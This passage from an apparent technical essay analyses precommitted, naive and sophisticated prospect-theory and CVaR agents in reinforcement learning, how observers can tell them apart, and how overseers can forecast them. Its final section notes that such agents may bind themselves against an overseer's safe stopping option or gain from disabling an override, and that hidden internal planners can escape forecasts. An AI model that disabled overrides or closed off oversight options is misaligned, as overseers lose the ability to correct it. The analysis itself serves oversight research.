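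The agent makes only one decision in each counterexample, so a naive agent would act in the same way. A problem from Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?*, separates all three types. The agent makes two decisions in a row, each between a sure loss of 5 and a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.9 and loses 10 otherwise. It scores returns by CVaR at a level of 0.1:

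| Agent | First decision | Second decision | CVaR from the start | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precommitted | gambles | gambles | 79 | 178 |
| Naive | gambles | loses 5 | −15 | 84 |
| Sophisticated | loses 5 | loses 5 | −10 | −10 |

(Zhou and colleagues give the first CVaR as 7.9, apparently a misplaced decimal point.) The distributional rule produces the last row. At the second decision, the worst tenth of the gamble's outcomes is a loss of 10, so the agent prefers to lose 5. Given that later choice, gambling at the first decision would lose 15 in the worst tenth of episodes, so the agent accepts a loss of 5 there too. Zhou and colleagues call this biased optimisation, which is fair if the designer wants the plan that is best as judged from the start. It is also the correct solution to the sophisticated agent's problem, although its mean return here is very poor.

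Their remedy is to score the whole return given the agent's history. In the deterministic environments they mainly analyse, the history contains past states and actions but not the rewards received, so at the second decision the agent still treats its first gamble as unresolved. Gambling again scores 79 and losing 5 scores −15, so it gambles. This agent re-evaluates at every state and still carries out the best initial plan, because its evaluation includes the risk it has already taken. The remedy wouldn't work at B in the two-decision example, because reaching B already reveals that the agent has escaped the 75% chance of nothing.

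Lim and Malik's remedy combines a distributional learner with the threshold method for CVaR. With this remedy, the agent in their first counterexample gambles as planned. They prove that the method finds the best policy if the policy depends only on the current state and the learner already has the right distributions. They left open whether learning always reaches those distributions.

*Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation* (Ramasubramanian, Niu and colleagues, 2021) applies CPT at each step and learns a policy that minimises the sum of the CPT-valued per-period costs. This objective differs from the CPT value of the whole return, so the agent's consistency over time is not evidence that it anticipates the reversals that come from optimising the whole-return value.

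### Small errors and near-ties

As with the further training described earlier, a distributional learner that switches to the 3000 at B acts like a naive agent until its estimate at A reflects the switch. If the designer stops training before then, the agent keeps the naive policy.

Near-ties cause a more persistent problem. Suppose the gamble at B wins with a probability of about 0.941, which gives it almost the same CPT value at B as the 3000. At A, however, entering is worth 333.7 if the agent will take the 3000 and about 417 if it will gamble, while the sure 800 is worth 358.7. A tiny error in the estimates at B can therefore reverse the decision at A, and if the preferred action at B keeps changing, the decision at A may keep changing too. This couldn't happen to a learner that maximises a mean, because two actions with nearly equal means at B contribute nearly equal amounts to the mean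 at A.

Bellemare and colleagues found that the learned distributions can be unstable while the policy is also improving. When the agent chooses by mean return, the means still converge, so this instability need not affect its behaviour. When it chooses by a distorted score, its choices also depend on the rest of the distribution. Zhou and colleagues prove that the usual convergence argument fails for distorted scores in general, and Dabney and colleagues left convergence as an open question. For long or endless tasks with neural networks, it is therefore safer to say that the rule is meant to produce sophisticated behaviour than that it does.

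### Algorithms that look for an equilibrium

Lesmana and Pun's backward policy iteration searches for the sophisticated policy directly. It keeps a separate rule for each time step and improves the last one first. It then moves back a step and evaluates each action as the agent at that time and state would, given the improved later rules. The process ends when no rule changes, and they prove that the final policy is an equilibrium.

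Ordinary policy iteration assumes that improving the action in one state makes no other state worse, which can fail under time inconsistency. In the two-decision example, switching from the gamble to the 3000 at B raises the value there from 898.1 to 1147.8 but lowers the value of entering from 385.5 to 333.7. Backward policy iteration still makes the switch because it gives later steps priority. It then updates the choice at A in response, and the agent takes the 800.

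Lesmana and Pun mention CPT as a motivation, but the objective they analyse has no probability weighting. Their objective is a sum of expected rewards, which may depend on when and where the agent evaluates them, plus a nonlinear function of the expected final state. This form covers hyperbolic discounting, shifting preferences and a penalty on variance. Their experiments use a portfolio problem that trades off mean against variance.

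In principle, CPT can be made to fit if only finitely many returns are possible. The designer adds markers to the final state that are 1 if the return reached a given level and 0 otherwise. The expected value of a marker is then the chance of reaching that level, and CPT is a nonlinear function of those chances. In the example, the levels are 800, 3000 and 4000:

| Option | Chances of reaching 800, 3000 and 4000 | CPT value |
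|---|---|---|
| Take the 3000 at B | 1, 1, 0 | 1147.8 |
| Gamble at B | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 898.1 |
| Enter at A, then take the 3000 | 0.25, 0.25, 0 | 333.7 |
| Take the 800 at A | 1, 0, 0 | 358.7 |

If the method has a marker for every possible return, it stores the same information as a distributional learner and makes the same choices. Lesmana and Pun did not try this, and it would take a lot of computation with hundreds of possible returns.

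*Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (Guo, Huang and Yu, 2026) presents a continuous-time algorithm that doesn't require knowledge of the environment's dynamics. The algorithm alternates between two stages. It first holds its predictions about the future selves' outcomes fixed, which turns the task into an ordinary control problem with an adjusted reward, and improves the policy by gradient steps. It then updates the predictions until they match the new policy. When neither stage changes anything, the current self is responding correctly to what the later selves will do.

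Their objective has the same general form as Lesmana and Pun's and also leaves out probability weighting. The marker construction doesn't carry over directly, since their state moves continuously and a marker jumps from 0 to 1. They prove that the second stage converges for a given policy, but not that the whole algorithm converges. In a portfolio problem with a penalty on variance, the learned policy came close to the known equilibrium after 10,000 episodes, helped by a parameterisation that matched the exact form of the solution. In a second problem, the learned policies varied noticeably more from run to run under discounting that causes time inconsistency than under ordinary discounting.

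An endless task has no last step to work backward from. *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (2026) adds a bonus for random behaviour to study when equilibria exist in such tasks and how to compute them. *Policy Iteration Achieves Regularized Equilibrium under Time Inconsistency* (2026) uses a similar idea in continuous time. Because a single moment has no duration, an equilibrium there is a policy from which the agent cannot gain, per unit of time, by deviating very briefly.

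The equilibrium an algorithm finds may not be a good one. Zhang (2023), in *Is a sophisticated agent always a wise one?*, shows that another plan can be better for some of the agent's selves without being worse for any. If the near-tie at B were exact, "take the 800 at A and the 3000 at B" and "enter and gamble" would both be equilibria. The agent at B would be indifferent between them, but the agent at A would get 358.7 from the first and about 417 from the second. A learner that only has to find an equilibrium could settle on the first.

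### How a naive agent can become sophisticated

Hu and Zhou study whether a naive agent becomes sophisticated by watching what it actually does. Their agent can stop or continue at each step of a random walk with a fixed end. The procedure is a repeated thought experiment:

1. In every state, the agent makes its best plan and takes the first action of that plan. Together, these actions form its naive strategy.
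2. The agent observes this strategy. In every state, it now chooses its best current action on the assumption that it will later act as it did in the previous round.
3. It repeats step 2 until its strategy stops changing.

In the two-decision example, one round is enough. The naive agent sees that it takes the 3000 at B, compares 333.7 with 358.7 and takes the 800 in the next round. Hu and Zhou prove that an episode with T periods needs at most T − 1 rounds, because the two types already agree at the last decision and each round extends the agreement back by at least one step.

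Hu and Zhou work through two CPT examples with five periods, for which the upper limit is four rounds. With a weighting parameter of 0.5, the naive agent starts gambling, mostly stops when it is ahead and continues when it is behind. After one round it refuses to start, and after two its whole strategy is sophisticated. With a weighting parameter of 0.9, the agent needs only one round to become sophisticated. They conclude that stronger probability weighting makes the change take longer. This is plausible, but the value exponent also differs between the examples (0.9 in the first and 0.5 in the second), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weighting.

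Behaviour doesn't always move steadily towards the sophisticated strategy. Hu and Zhou also study an agent that puts off an unpleasant task because it gives extra weight to the present. In one version, the agent would rather do the task at the next date than now, but would rather do it now than two dates later. With five dates and a deadline at the fifth, the rounds go as follows:

| Round | Dates at which the agent would do the task |
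|---|---|
| Naive strategy | 5 |
| After one round | 1, 2, 3 and 5 |
| After two rounds | 3 and 5 |
| After three rounds (sophisticated) | 1, 3 and 5 |

Over successive rounds, the agent's choice at the first date changes from waiting to acting, back to waiting, and finally to acting again. After one round it acts, as the sophisticated agent does, but for the wrong reason, because it expects that it would otherwise delay until the deadline. This reversal comes from discounting and involves no CPT, but it shows that a learner's behaviour partway through the process need not lie between that of the two types.

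In the thought experiment, the agent also observes its actions in every state, including states it would never reach in ordinary episodes. In the five-period example with a parameter of 0.9, the naive agent stops immediately, so ordinary episodes would give it no evidence about its later choices. After one round of the thought experiment, it sometimes continues. A reinforcement learner would need exploration, or a way to query its own policy, to find out what it would do in later periods. It would also have to use the actions it observes as its prediction. A receding-horizon planner that always assumes it will follow its current plan stays naive no matter how often it records itself deviating.

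Huang, Nguyen-Huu and Zhou (2019), in *General Stopping Behaviors of Naïve and Non-Committed Sophisticated Agents*, prove a similar result for an agent that can stop a process at any moment, such as a stock owner deciding when to sell. In each round, the agent compares stopping now with continuing until its later selves would stop. It switches to the better option and leaves its rule unchanged where the two are equal. If the process moves continuously along a single dimension and some further conditions hold, repeating this from any starting rule converges to an equilibrium. In that setting, each round can only add states in which the agent stops.

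They apply the result to an agent that distorts probabilities, but without the reference point and separate treatment of losses that CPT adds. In some of their examples, a single round turns the naive rule into an equilibrium, but different starting rules can lead to different equilibria. Stopping immediately in every state is always an equilibrium, because an agent whose next self will stop at once gains nothing by continuing for an instant. Two learners with the same preference in the same environment could therefore become sophisticated yet behave differently, depending on the strategies they started with.

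## How can an observer tell which type a trained agent is?

In the two-decision example, only a precommitted agent gambles at B. Naive and sophisticated agents both take the 3000 there, so an observer also needs to see the choice at A, where the naive agent enters and the sophisticated agent takes the 800.

The test also depends on the sure amount at A. The precommitted and naive agents enter if it is below about 868, and the sophisticated agent if it is below about 737. If the observer offered 700, all three would enter, and the naive and sophisticated agents would also act alike at B. If the observer offered 900, an agent with deterministic plans would take it whatever its type.

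A single episode is weak evidence of an agent's type. Under the best randomised plan, the agent enters only 86% of the time, so a precommitted agent will sometimes take the 800 instead. Even when an agent enters, it never reaches B three times out of four. The observer also has to know the agent's CPT parameters and its estimates of the odds, because otherwise other explanations could fit the same choices.

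### Finding an abandoned plan

A naive agent enters intending to gamble, but the observer sees only that it enters and takes the 3000. An expected-utility maximiser might do the same without ever changing its plan. For example, if its utilities for 0, 800, 3000 and 4000 are 0, 1, 5 and 6, entering and taking the 3000 has an expected utility of 1.25, which is higher than that of taking the 800 or of entering and gambling.

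Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Revealed preferences for dynamically inconsistent models*, study what an observer can conclude when plans are invisible. Their solution is to compare choices from several menus. In the example, the observer can remove one of the options at B, tell the agent, and see whether its choice at A changes:

| Options at B | Precommitted | Naive | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
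| 3000 or gamble | enters, gambles | enters, takes 3000 | takes 800 |
| Gamble only | enters, gambles | enters, gambles | enters, gambles |
| 3000 only | takes 800 | takes 800 | takes 800 |

When the observer removes the gamble, the naive agent stops entering, even though it never took the gamble when it was available. A sophisticated agent, whatever its preferences, would know that it will take the 3000 in both cases, so it would make the same choice at A with or without the gamble. The expected-utility maximiser above would keep entering.

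Removing the 3000 can instead rule out a naive agent. The sophisticated agent now enters because it no longer expects to give up the gamble at B. A naive agent willing to enter for the gamble would have entered before, since the gamble was already available. Echenique and Tserenjigmid turn these two kinds of contradiction into general conditions, one for each type. For two-period problems in which the agent never makes the same first choice twice, they prove that choices fit a type exactly when they meet its condition. The conditions assume strict preferences and error-free choices, so an observer would have to compare frequencies if the policy randomises.

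### A sequence of tests

With access to the agent and its environment, an observer can do more than change the menu:

1. Before the agent acts at A, record the action it expects to take at B and the return it predicts if it enters.
2. Let it enter and record what it does at B.
3. In other episodes, offer it a binding commitment at A. For a fee of 20, it can fix the gamble as its action at B.
4. Start it at B, once with the history it would have had after entering from A and once as a new episode.

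| Test | Precommitted | Naive | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted return on entering | 4000 with probability 0.20 | 4000 with probability 0.20 | 3000 with probability 0.25 |
| Choice at B | gambles | takes 3000 | takes 3000, if placed there |
| Commitment for a fee of 20 | declines, enters | declines, enters | pays, enters |
| Restart at B with history | gambles | takes 3000 | takes 3000 |
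| Restart at B without history | depends on how it keeps to its plan | takes 3000 | takes 3000 |

The agent's prediction is the most direct evidence of naivety. If the naive agent's prediction were right, the chance of 20 entries without a return of 4000 would be only about 1%, but this agent never gets 4000. A wrong prediction can also come from mistaken beliefs about the odds or from unfinished training, so the observer should record the expected action as well as the return. An agent that expects to gamble and then takes the 3000 has mispredicted its own action, whatever it believes about the odds. If it corrects the prediction after more training and starts taking the 800, it was becoming sophisticated.

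Some agents have no prediction to record. A distributional learner stores a prediction for every action, and a planner has to compute one, but a policy trained by gradient updates may contain only action probabilities. The observer could train a second network to predict the policy's returns, but that network would describe what the policy does and couldn't reveal a mistaken expectation.

Economists have long treated paying for commitment as a sign of sophistication, and Echenique and Tserenjigmid repeat the term "smoking guns" for such evidence. The fee has to be above zero, because the naive and precommitted agents are indifferent to a free commitment and might accept it. It also has to be below about 24, or the sophisticated agent will refuse. That agent values entering with the commitment as much as a sure 868, which is 68 more than it can get otherwise, but it won't pay close to 68 because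 the fee turns every return of 0 into a loss, and loss aversion gives losses extra weight. As a control, the observer can offer to fix the 3000 instead. None of the three types would pay for this, so an agent that does is probably responding to something else about the offer.

If a policy was not trained on such an offer, its response depends on how its network generalises, so the designer would have to include the offer in the training episodes. A planner doesn't need that training, as long as its model of the environment contains the offer.

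### What a restart can show

The result of a restart depends on what information the agent receives. If a fixed policy's only inputs at B are the state, the time and the reward so far, and the observer sets them to the same values in both restarts, the policy will choose the gamble with the same probability in both. The observer therefore can't tell from its behaviour whether it was restarted, and the matching results aren't evidence that it remembers a plan from A.

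A planner that keeps A as the start of its objective gambles when it has its history. Without that history, B becomes the start of a new episode and the planner takes the 3000. It is precommitted in both cases, but to a plan made at A in the first and at B in the second. An agent that carries a CVaR threshold from the start of the episode changes its choice for the same reason if the observer deletes the threshold.

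A difference between the restarts doesn't always mean that the agent is precommitted. In the earlier betting example, even a naive agent accepts the bet if it knows it has lost 100 and declines if the observer resets its accumulated reward to 0. This problem doesn't arise at B because the agent has collected nothing by then. Elsewhere, the observer should keep the accumulated reward and delete only the rest of the history.

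Restarting the agent at B also reveals little if its policy always takes the 800, since training may never have shaped its action at B. A sophisticated learner that explored enough will have learned what to choose there, but the observer can't tell from the action alone whether it was learned.

### The gridworld experiment

Gagne and Dayan designed a gridworld in which agents with the same risk measure behave differently. The agent starts in the top left corner and moves left or right. It receives a reward of 3 for reaching the goal by leaving on the right, −2 for quitting by leaving on the left, and −15 for falling off the bottom into a lava pit. The agent slips downwards with probability 0.08 when it moves right and 0.04 when it moves left, so each step towards the goal is riskier than a step towards quitting.

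They compared three agents that use CVaR at a risk level of 0.18, which is the average return over the worst 18% of episodes:

- The precommitted agent heads for the goal from every state, even in the bottom row, where one more slip drops it into the lava.
- The fixed-risk agent applies the level of 0.18 afresh in every state, using the distributional rule from the previous section. It sets off towards the goal but turns back to quit if it slips to a lower row.
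- The nested agent, whose values at each step already include later CVaRs, quits from the start.

In all 20,000 simulated runs of each agent, the action depended only on the agent's position and not on the time, although the precommitted agent sometimes reached the same position with different adjusted risk levels.

The gridworld also contains a restart test. If the precommitted agent started in the bottom row with a risk level of 0.18, it would head left and quit. When it slips there from the top, it heads right, because episodes with that slip are already among the worst 18% as judged from the start, and continuing towards the goal improves the average of that 18%.

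The fixed-risk agent looks naive when it turns back, but its calculation at the start already includes turning back after a slip. A truly naive agent would also head right at the start, like the precommitted agent, and turn left in the bottom row, so these choices can't separate naive from sophisticated behaviour. An observer would need to know what the agent predicts at the start, or offer it a way to commit. Gagne and Dayan suggest a similar experiment with people, who could buy insurance at the start against one or more slips. The experimenter could then compare what people paid with what they did later.

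The risk level matters as much as the sure amount did at A. At much higher levels all three agents head for the goal from every state, and at much lower levels all three quit. Many existing tasks don't separate the agents at any level. When Gagne and Dayan analysed the choices of 792 people in a popular task with two decisions per trial, the three versions of CVaR gave equivalent results.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about CPT agents. CVaR depends only on the worst outcomes, so a CVaR agent can't overweight the chance of a large win, which is what led Barberis's gambler to enter the casino. Gagne and Dayan also computed the policies from known odds instead of training them. For the precommitted agent they used an updated risk level, a method that Hau and colleagues later proved can select the wrong policy, so this agent may not follow exactly the plan that is best as judged from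 the start.

### Why caution is a poor sign of type

In the gridworld, the nested agent is the most cautious and the precommitted agent the least, but this order doesn't hold in general and can even change along a single route. In a companion paper, *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021), Gagne and Dayan simulated a journey past a lava pit. The nested agent went straight up to the top of the grid before crossing, while the precommitted agent passed closer to the pit early on but kept further away towards the end.

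The precommitted agent's risk level rises after bad luck, which makes it act more like an agent that maximises the mean, and falls after good luck, which makes it more cautious.

This reverses the order in the balloon task, a common psychological test of risk-taking. Each pump adds a little money, but the balloon may burst and wipe out everything earned on it. The player can stop at any time and keep the money. *Exploring Optimal Risk-Sensitive Behavior in the Balloon Analogue Risk Task (BART)* (Sui, Dayan and Lloyd, 2024) compared precommitted and nested CVaR agents in a version with at most eight pumps and a constant chance of bursting. When the agents knew this chance, the precommitted agent was more cautious at every risk level below 1. Until the balloon bursts, an agent can have only good luck, so the precommitted agent's risk level can only fall.

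A small calculation shows the size of the effect. Let each pump add 1, with a 10% chance of bursting and a risk level of 0.55. A plan to pump N times returns N with probability 0.9^N and otherwise 0, so its CVaR at the start is

N × (0.9^N − 0.45) / 0.55

as long as the bracket is positive. This is highest for three pumps, at 1.52, so the precommitted agent stops after three. The nested agent treats each 10% risk as 0.1/0.55, or about 18%, and stops after five.

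The naive and sophisticated agents also stop after five. Once three pumps have succeeded, one more gives a 90% chance of 4, with a CVaR of 3.27 compared with 3 for stopping. A fifth pump also has a higher CVaR than stopping, but a sixth does not. But at the start, the naive agent expects to stop after three pumps and the sophisticated agent after five. An observer could identify the precommitted agent by counting pumps, but has to record an agent's initial plan to tell the naive agent from the sophisticated and nested ones.

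An observer who doesn't know the risk level can't even identify the precommitted agent this way, because a nested agent with a lower level might also stop after three pumps. These results come from calculations and simulations, and the project page *Optimal Risk-Sensitive Behavior in the Balloon Analogue Risk Task (BART)* lists empirical tests of the models' predictions as a next step.

### Inferring preferences under the wrong type

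So far the observer has known the agent's preferences and looked for its type. Often the observer wants to infer the preferences themselves, and most methods for doing this assume a type. Inverse reinforcement learning, for example, looks for rewards that would explain an agent's behaviour, usually assuming that the agent follows one consistent plan with some random errors.

An observer who knows a precommitted CPT agent's value function can still misjudge its probability weighting by assuming that it applies CPT afresh at B. The agent gambles at B, as an expected-utility maximiser with the same value function would. Under the observer's assumption, it would gamble only if it gave an 80% chance a weight of at least 0.776, which implies a weighting parameter above about 0.91. The true parameter is 0.61. With any parameter from 0.91 to 1, the observer would predict that the agent takes the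 800 at A, but it usually enters.

An observer who sees the agent enter and then gamble could instead conclude that it maximises expected utility and likes risk slightly, since a utility of x^1.05 explains both choices. The observer would discover the mistake only after the designer changed the environment so that entering always led to B and retrained the agent. The CPT learner's best plan would then be to take the 3000, while the expected-utility model would still predict the gamble.

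The opposite mistake can make a sophisticated agent look more timid than it is. The agent takes the 800 even though it prefers a 20% chance of 4000 and would give up some reward to secure that chance. An observer who thinks the agent could have carried out any plan would wrongly conclude that it dislikes that gamble.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) addresses a similar problem by inferring an agent's preferences and type together. Its agents discount hyperbolically and walk through a small grid of streets to find a place to eat. The shortest way to a vegetarian cafe passes a donut shop. A naive agent that prefers the cafe sets off on this route but gives in when it gets close to the donuts. A sophisticated agent foresees this and takes a longer route. In the model, the two differ only in how they predict their next action.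 The naive agent assumes that it will still be measuring delays from today when it takes that action, while the sophisticated agent assumes that it will measure them from the moment it acts.

The program starts with a range of possible agents, which differ in type, preferences, beliefs, discounting and amount of random error. It computes how probable each one is given the observed actions. In one test, the agent chose the donut shop twice and the cafe once, taking the longer route to the cafe. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the cafe. A model without time inconsistency inferred that the agent preferred donuts and treated the cafe visit as an error.

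The evidence for either answer is thin. Evans and colleagues showed the same three episodes to 50 people, and 54% inferred a preference for the cafe. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the result is consistent with an even split. People's judgements are also an uncertain standard, since nobody knows the true preferences of an invented agent. In another test, where observers didn't know whether the agent's beliefs were accurate, both people and the program rated a false belief, or a preference for one donut shop over another, as a better explanation than naivety or sophistication. Naivety and sophistication explain the route only for a narrow range of preferences.

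A CPT agent's actions also depend on its beliefs. An agent that wrongly believes the gamble at B wins 95% of the time will gamble there whatever its type. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies the general problem of which actions an AI might take when the observer is uncertain about the AI's model of the world.

Knowing the type doesn't remove all the ambiguity. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines the same three types for agents whose discounting makes them inconsistent over time, and calls the precommitted one "resolute". In its example, buying a gym membership gives a reward of −1, exercising next gives −16, and the benefit afterwards is 30. If the agent weights successive rewards by 1, 1/2 and 1/3, counted from the present, the plan is worth 1 at the start, but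 once the agent has bought the membership, exercising is worth −1. The resolute agent buys and exercises, the naive agent buys and goes home, and the sophisticated agent goes home without buying. An observer can tell the type from the behaviour here because they know the rewards.

Skalse and Abate then prove that even if an observer knows an agent's complete policy, type and discounting, the observer generally can't determine its rewards well enough to predict what an agent with the same rewards but different discounting would do. For example, an agent that halves the weight of the next step's reward values a reward of −1 now and 4 at the next step at 1 in total, the same as a reward of 1 now and 0 at the next step. If the agent has no choice to make in between, an observer can't tell these two sequences apart from its behaviour, but an agent that doesn't discount would value them at 3 and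 1. Skalse and Abate name prospect theory as a topic for future work, so their theorems don't yet establish how much a CPT agent's behaviour reveals.

Recent work on other kinds of agent shows that a wrong model doesn't always fit as well as it does at B. In *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, Gagne and Dayan simulated risk-averse agents with no habit of repeating earlier choices. When they fitted a model that ignored risk, the results pointed to such a habit or to slow learning. By contrast, *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes a simulated driver with limited attention whose behaviour the standard method couldn't capture, even with adjustments to the rewards, the discounting and the amount of random error. An observer who sees such a poor fit at least knows that something is wrong.

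An agent's type is even harder to identify while it is still learning. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, point out that earlier methods, including that of Evans and colleagues, assume a fixed policy. They prove that if a learner's average shortfall from the best policy approaches zero over time, an observer can do almost as well by copying its latest action in each state. But no method is guaranteed to recover how much the learner values each action. Their learners have consistent preferences, so the results don't cover a learner that changes type. If a CPT learner stops entering at A, it may have become sophisticated, or it may have learned that the odds are worse than it thought.

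Choices that look like prospect theory don't prove that an agent has prospect-theory preferences. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (Chen, 2026) studies an agent that maximises its mean discounted reward but can fall into a catastrophe from which it can't recover. In one environment, it can move up by 1 for certain or take a gamble that gains 24 with probability 0.65 and otherwise loses 30. The gamble gains 5.1 on average, but the agent avoids it in the 30 states nearest the catastrophe. Further away, losing 30 lowers the value of its position about 2.23 times as much as winning 24 raises it, close to Tversky and Kahneman's λ of 2.25. In a declining environment, the same kind of agent gambles near the catastrophe even though the gamble loses more on average. It does this without any probability weighting, and it never abandons a plan. To avoid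 mistaking such an agent for a CPT agent, an observer should also test it on gambles that can't bring it closer to the catastrophe.

### Tests on CPT-trained policies

No published experiment seems to apply these tests to a policy trained on CPT returns. Lepel and Barakat's simulations compare attitudes to risk and the efficiency of training methods, but don't test whether a policy keeps to a plan. According to Gagne and Dayan, how prospect theory works over a sequence of decisions is a largely open question, in theory as well as in experiments.

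The two-decision example would be enough for a first experiment. A researcher could train one policy on whole-episode CPT returns, copy it and add a planner that reapplies CPT at B, and train a distributional learner that uses the CPT score both to learn and to act. If the analysis is right, the original policy should usually enter and gamble, the copy with the planner should usually enter and take the 3000, and the distributional learner should take the 800. A policy that enters too rarely at the start of training could get stuck taking the 800 and look sophisticated, so the researcher should repeat the training from several starting points.

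## What does each type mean for predicting and overseeing an agent?

An overseer has to predict what an agent will do and step in if necessary. This requires knowing the agent's CPT parameters, and also how training went if the agent is precommitted, how it replans if it is naive, or what options it will have late in the episode if it is sophisticated.

### Forecasting a precommitted agent

To predict what a precommitted agent will do, an overseer needs the start-state distribution and odds used in training, the CPT parameters, and the trained policy's return distribution. These determine the local utility function φ, which predicts the agent's choice in any state visited in training. In the two-decision example, φ favours the gamble at B, so the overseer predicts that the agent will gamble. An overseer who instead applies CPT at B will predict the wrong action.

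For an agent that always enters, gambling at B raises the share of all episodes that end with nothing from 75% to only 80%. The choice can still look reckless at B, because the agent gives up a certain 3000 and accepts a 20% risk of getting nothing. The training score depends on the share of all episodes, not on the share of those that reach B. If failures at B are especially harmful to someone, the designer has to include that harm in the rewards or forbid the gamble.

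The agents also differ in the sure amount they would need to be offered at B to give up the gamble. A naive or sophisticated agent accepts anything above about 2270. A planner that still computes CPT from A, and compares only deterministic plans, needs about 3530. A fixed policy that never met such an offer in training may not respond to it at all, so an overseer can't rely on a better offer to stop it.

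The plan can also become outdated. Suppose the gamble's chance of winning falls from 80% to 50% after training, and nothing in the agent's inputs reveals this. The agent keeps entering and gambling, which is now worth 307.1 from A, although the sure 800 is worth 358.7. Lesmana and Pun warn that a random environment can drift away from what a precommitted agent anticipated, especially over a long horizon. Random events that training covered are less of a problem, because the policy already has an action for each of them. Any frozen policy can become outdated in the same way. A sophisticated policy trained on the original odds would keep taking the 800 even if the gamble's chance of winning rose to 95%, which would make entering worth about 419.

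### Forecasting a naive agent

A naive agent's plan describes what it would do if it never replanned, so the overseer can't use it as a forecast. To predict the agent's actions, the overseer has to run its planner at the start, keep only the first action, run the planner again in each state that could follow, and continue to the end of the episode. The overseer therefore needs access to the planner and its model of the environment, and needs to know when the agent replans.

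This matters most when an overseer approves a plan because it limits losses. In a simplified version of Barberis's casino, the gambler plans to place five $10 bets but leave at the first net loss, which limits the loss to $10. If, once inside, the gambler instead leaves at the first net gain and otherwise places all five bets, the chance of losing $30 or more is 5 in 32, or about 16%. Average winnings are zero under both strategies, so an overseer who monitors only the average wouldn't notice the switch.

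### Forecasting a sophisticated agent

The overseer can predict what a sophisticated agent will do by reasoning as it does, from the last decision backwards. To do this, the overseer needs to know the later options accurately, including any that the overseer plans to add or remove. When the options at B are nearly tied, as in the earlier example, an overseer who knows the later odds only roughly may mispredict even the agent's first action.

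The agent's past behaviour can also mislead. An overseer may see it take the 800 in thousands of episodes and still not learn that it would pay a fee of 20 to fix the gamble as its action at B. Paying the fee removes the 3000 from its later options. If the 3000 represents stopping early with a safe result, the overseer may want to keep that option available.

The agent can do this without being in conflict with the overseer, since it only wants to prevent its own later choice. The overseer can withhold actions that close off later options, or make sure that a commitment binds the agent without disabling the overseer's means of stopping it. Withholding these actions has a drawback, because the agent will then turn down plans it would have carried out if it could bind itself.

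Precommitted and naive agents don't give up reward to commit themselves in advance, but they may still learn to avoid an overseer's restrictions. If an overseer always forces the 3000 at B, a precommitted learner's best option is the 800, worth 358.7. It would gain from any action that disabled the override and made the plan worth 385.5 possible again.

### Could a trained network contain its own planner?

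The forecast for a precommitted policy assumed that the policy makes no new evaluations during the episode. But a neural network might learn to plan internally, even though its designers added no planner. It could then make new plans in unfamiliar states, and an overseer who knew only the trained plan would not predict them.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found planning of this kind in an agent without an explicit model of its environment. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict from the network's activations where the agent would later move and which way it would push each box. The predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

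To test whether the network uses the routes it represents, Bush and colleagues changed its activations to represent a longer route in levels where the agent normally takes a short one. Depending on the layer they changed, the agent walked the longer route in 90% to 99% of levels and pushed a box along the longer route in 56% to 81%. Changes based on untrained classifiers succeeded in 4% to 34%. The agent also formed plans in unfamiliar levels, such as ones with extra boxes or with walls that appeared and disappeared, but the evidence for this consists of selected examples. They leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

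In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in a similar network. Certain parts of its memory store future moves. The network extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and when a route hits an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and removes it. The training reward deducts 0.1 for every step, but the network's stored values don't represent the length of a path. It tends to choose shorter paths only because they connect first, and Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two paths. This shows that a network can plan with values that differ from its training reward, though they call the difference benign here.

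Applying this to CPT agents is conjecture. Sokoban has no randomness once the level is set, and its agents learn from mean rewards, so the reversal at B can't occur there. If a network trained on whole-episode CPT returns did develop a planner, training would favour one whose choices match the best plan from A. A planner that applied CPT afresh at B would take the 3000 and lower the training score. The network seems more likely to plan with fixed values resembling φ.

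Such a network could depart from its trained actions without becoming naive, and its new plans could be wrong. Suppose the environment changes so that entering always leads to B. The best deterministic plan is then to take the 3000. The agent would plan competently, but with the old φ, which no longer suits the environment and still favours the gamble.

An internal plan also doesn't always determine what the agent does. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the network that proposes moves for the chess program Leela Chess Zero. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer ranked the right move highest but the network's final output was a different move. In these puzzles the network's look-ahead worked normally, but its last layers shifted towards safer moves. When they steered the network away from safer moves, it solved 71.7%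 of the puzzles. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the same network can process positions up to seven moves ahead, but that its look-ahead varies greatly with the position. An overseer who finds a plan inside a network still has to check that the agent follows it.

An overseer can't assume that an agent's future behavior will be readable from its network, because this may depend on details of training. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025), a decoder could predict an agent's past and future positions from the state of its network, even across different arenas. But the decoder did no better than chance when the agent was trained without an additional objective that rewarded predicting position.

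Some of this inspection can be automated. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave a group of AI research agents a trained Sokoban agent but withheld the findings of Bush and colleagues. The research agents recovered 75.8% of 11 findings on average. They were better at locating information about future moves than at showing that changing this information changes the Sokoban agent's behaviour, and they did not discover that it searches from both ends. The causal test matters more to an overseer because it shows whether a plan affects the agent's actions.

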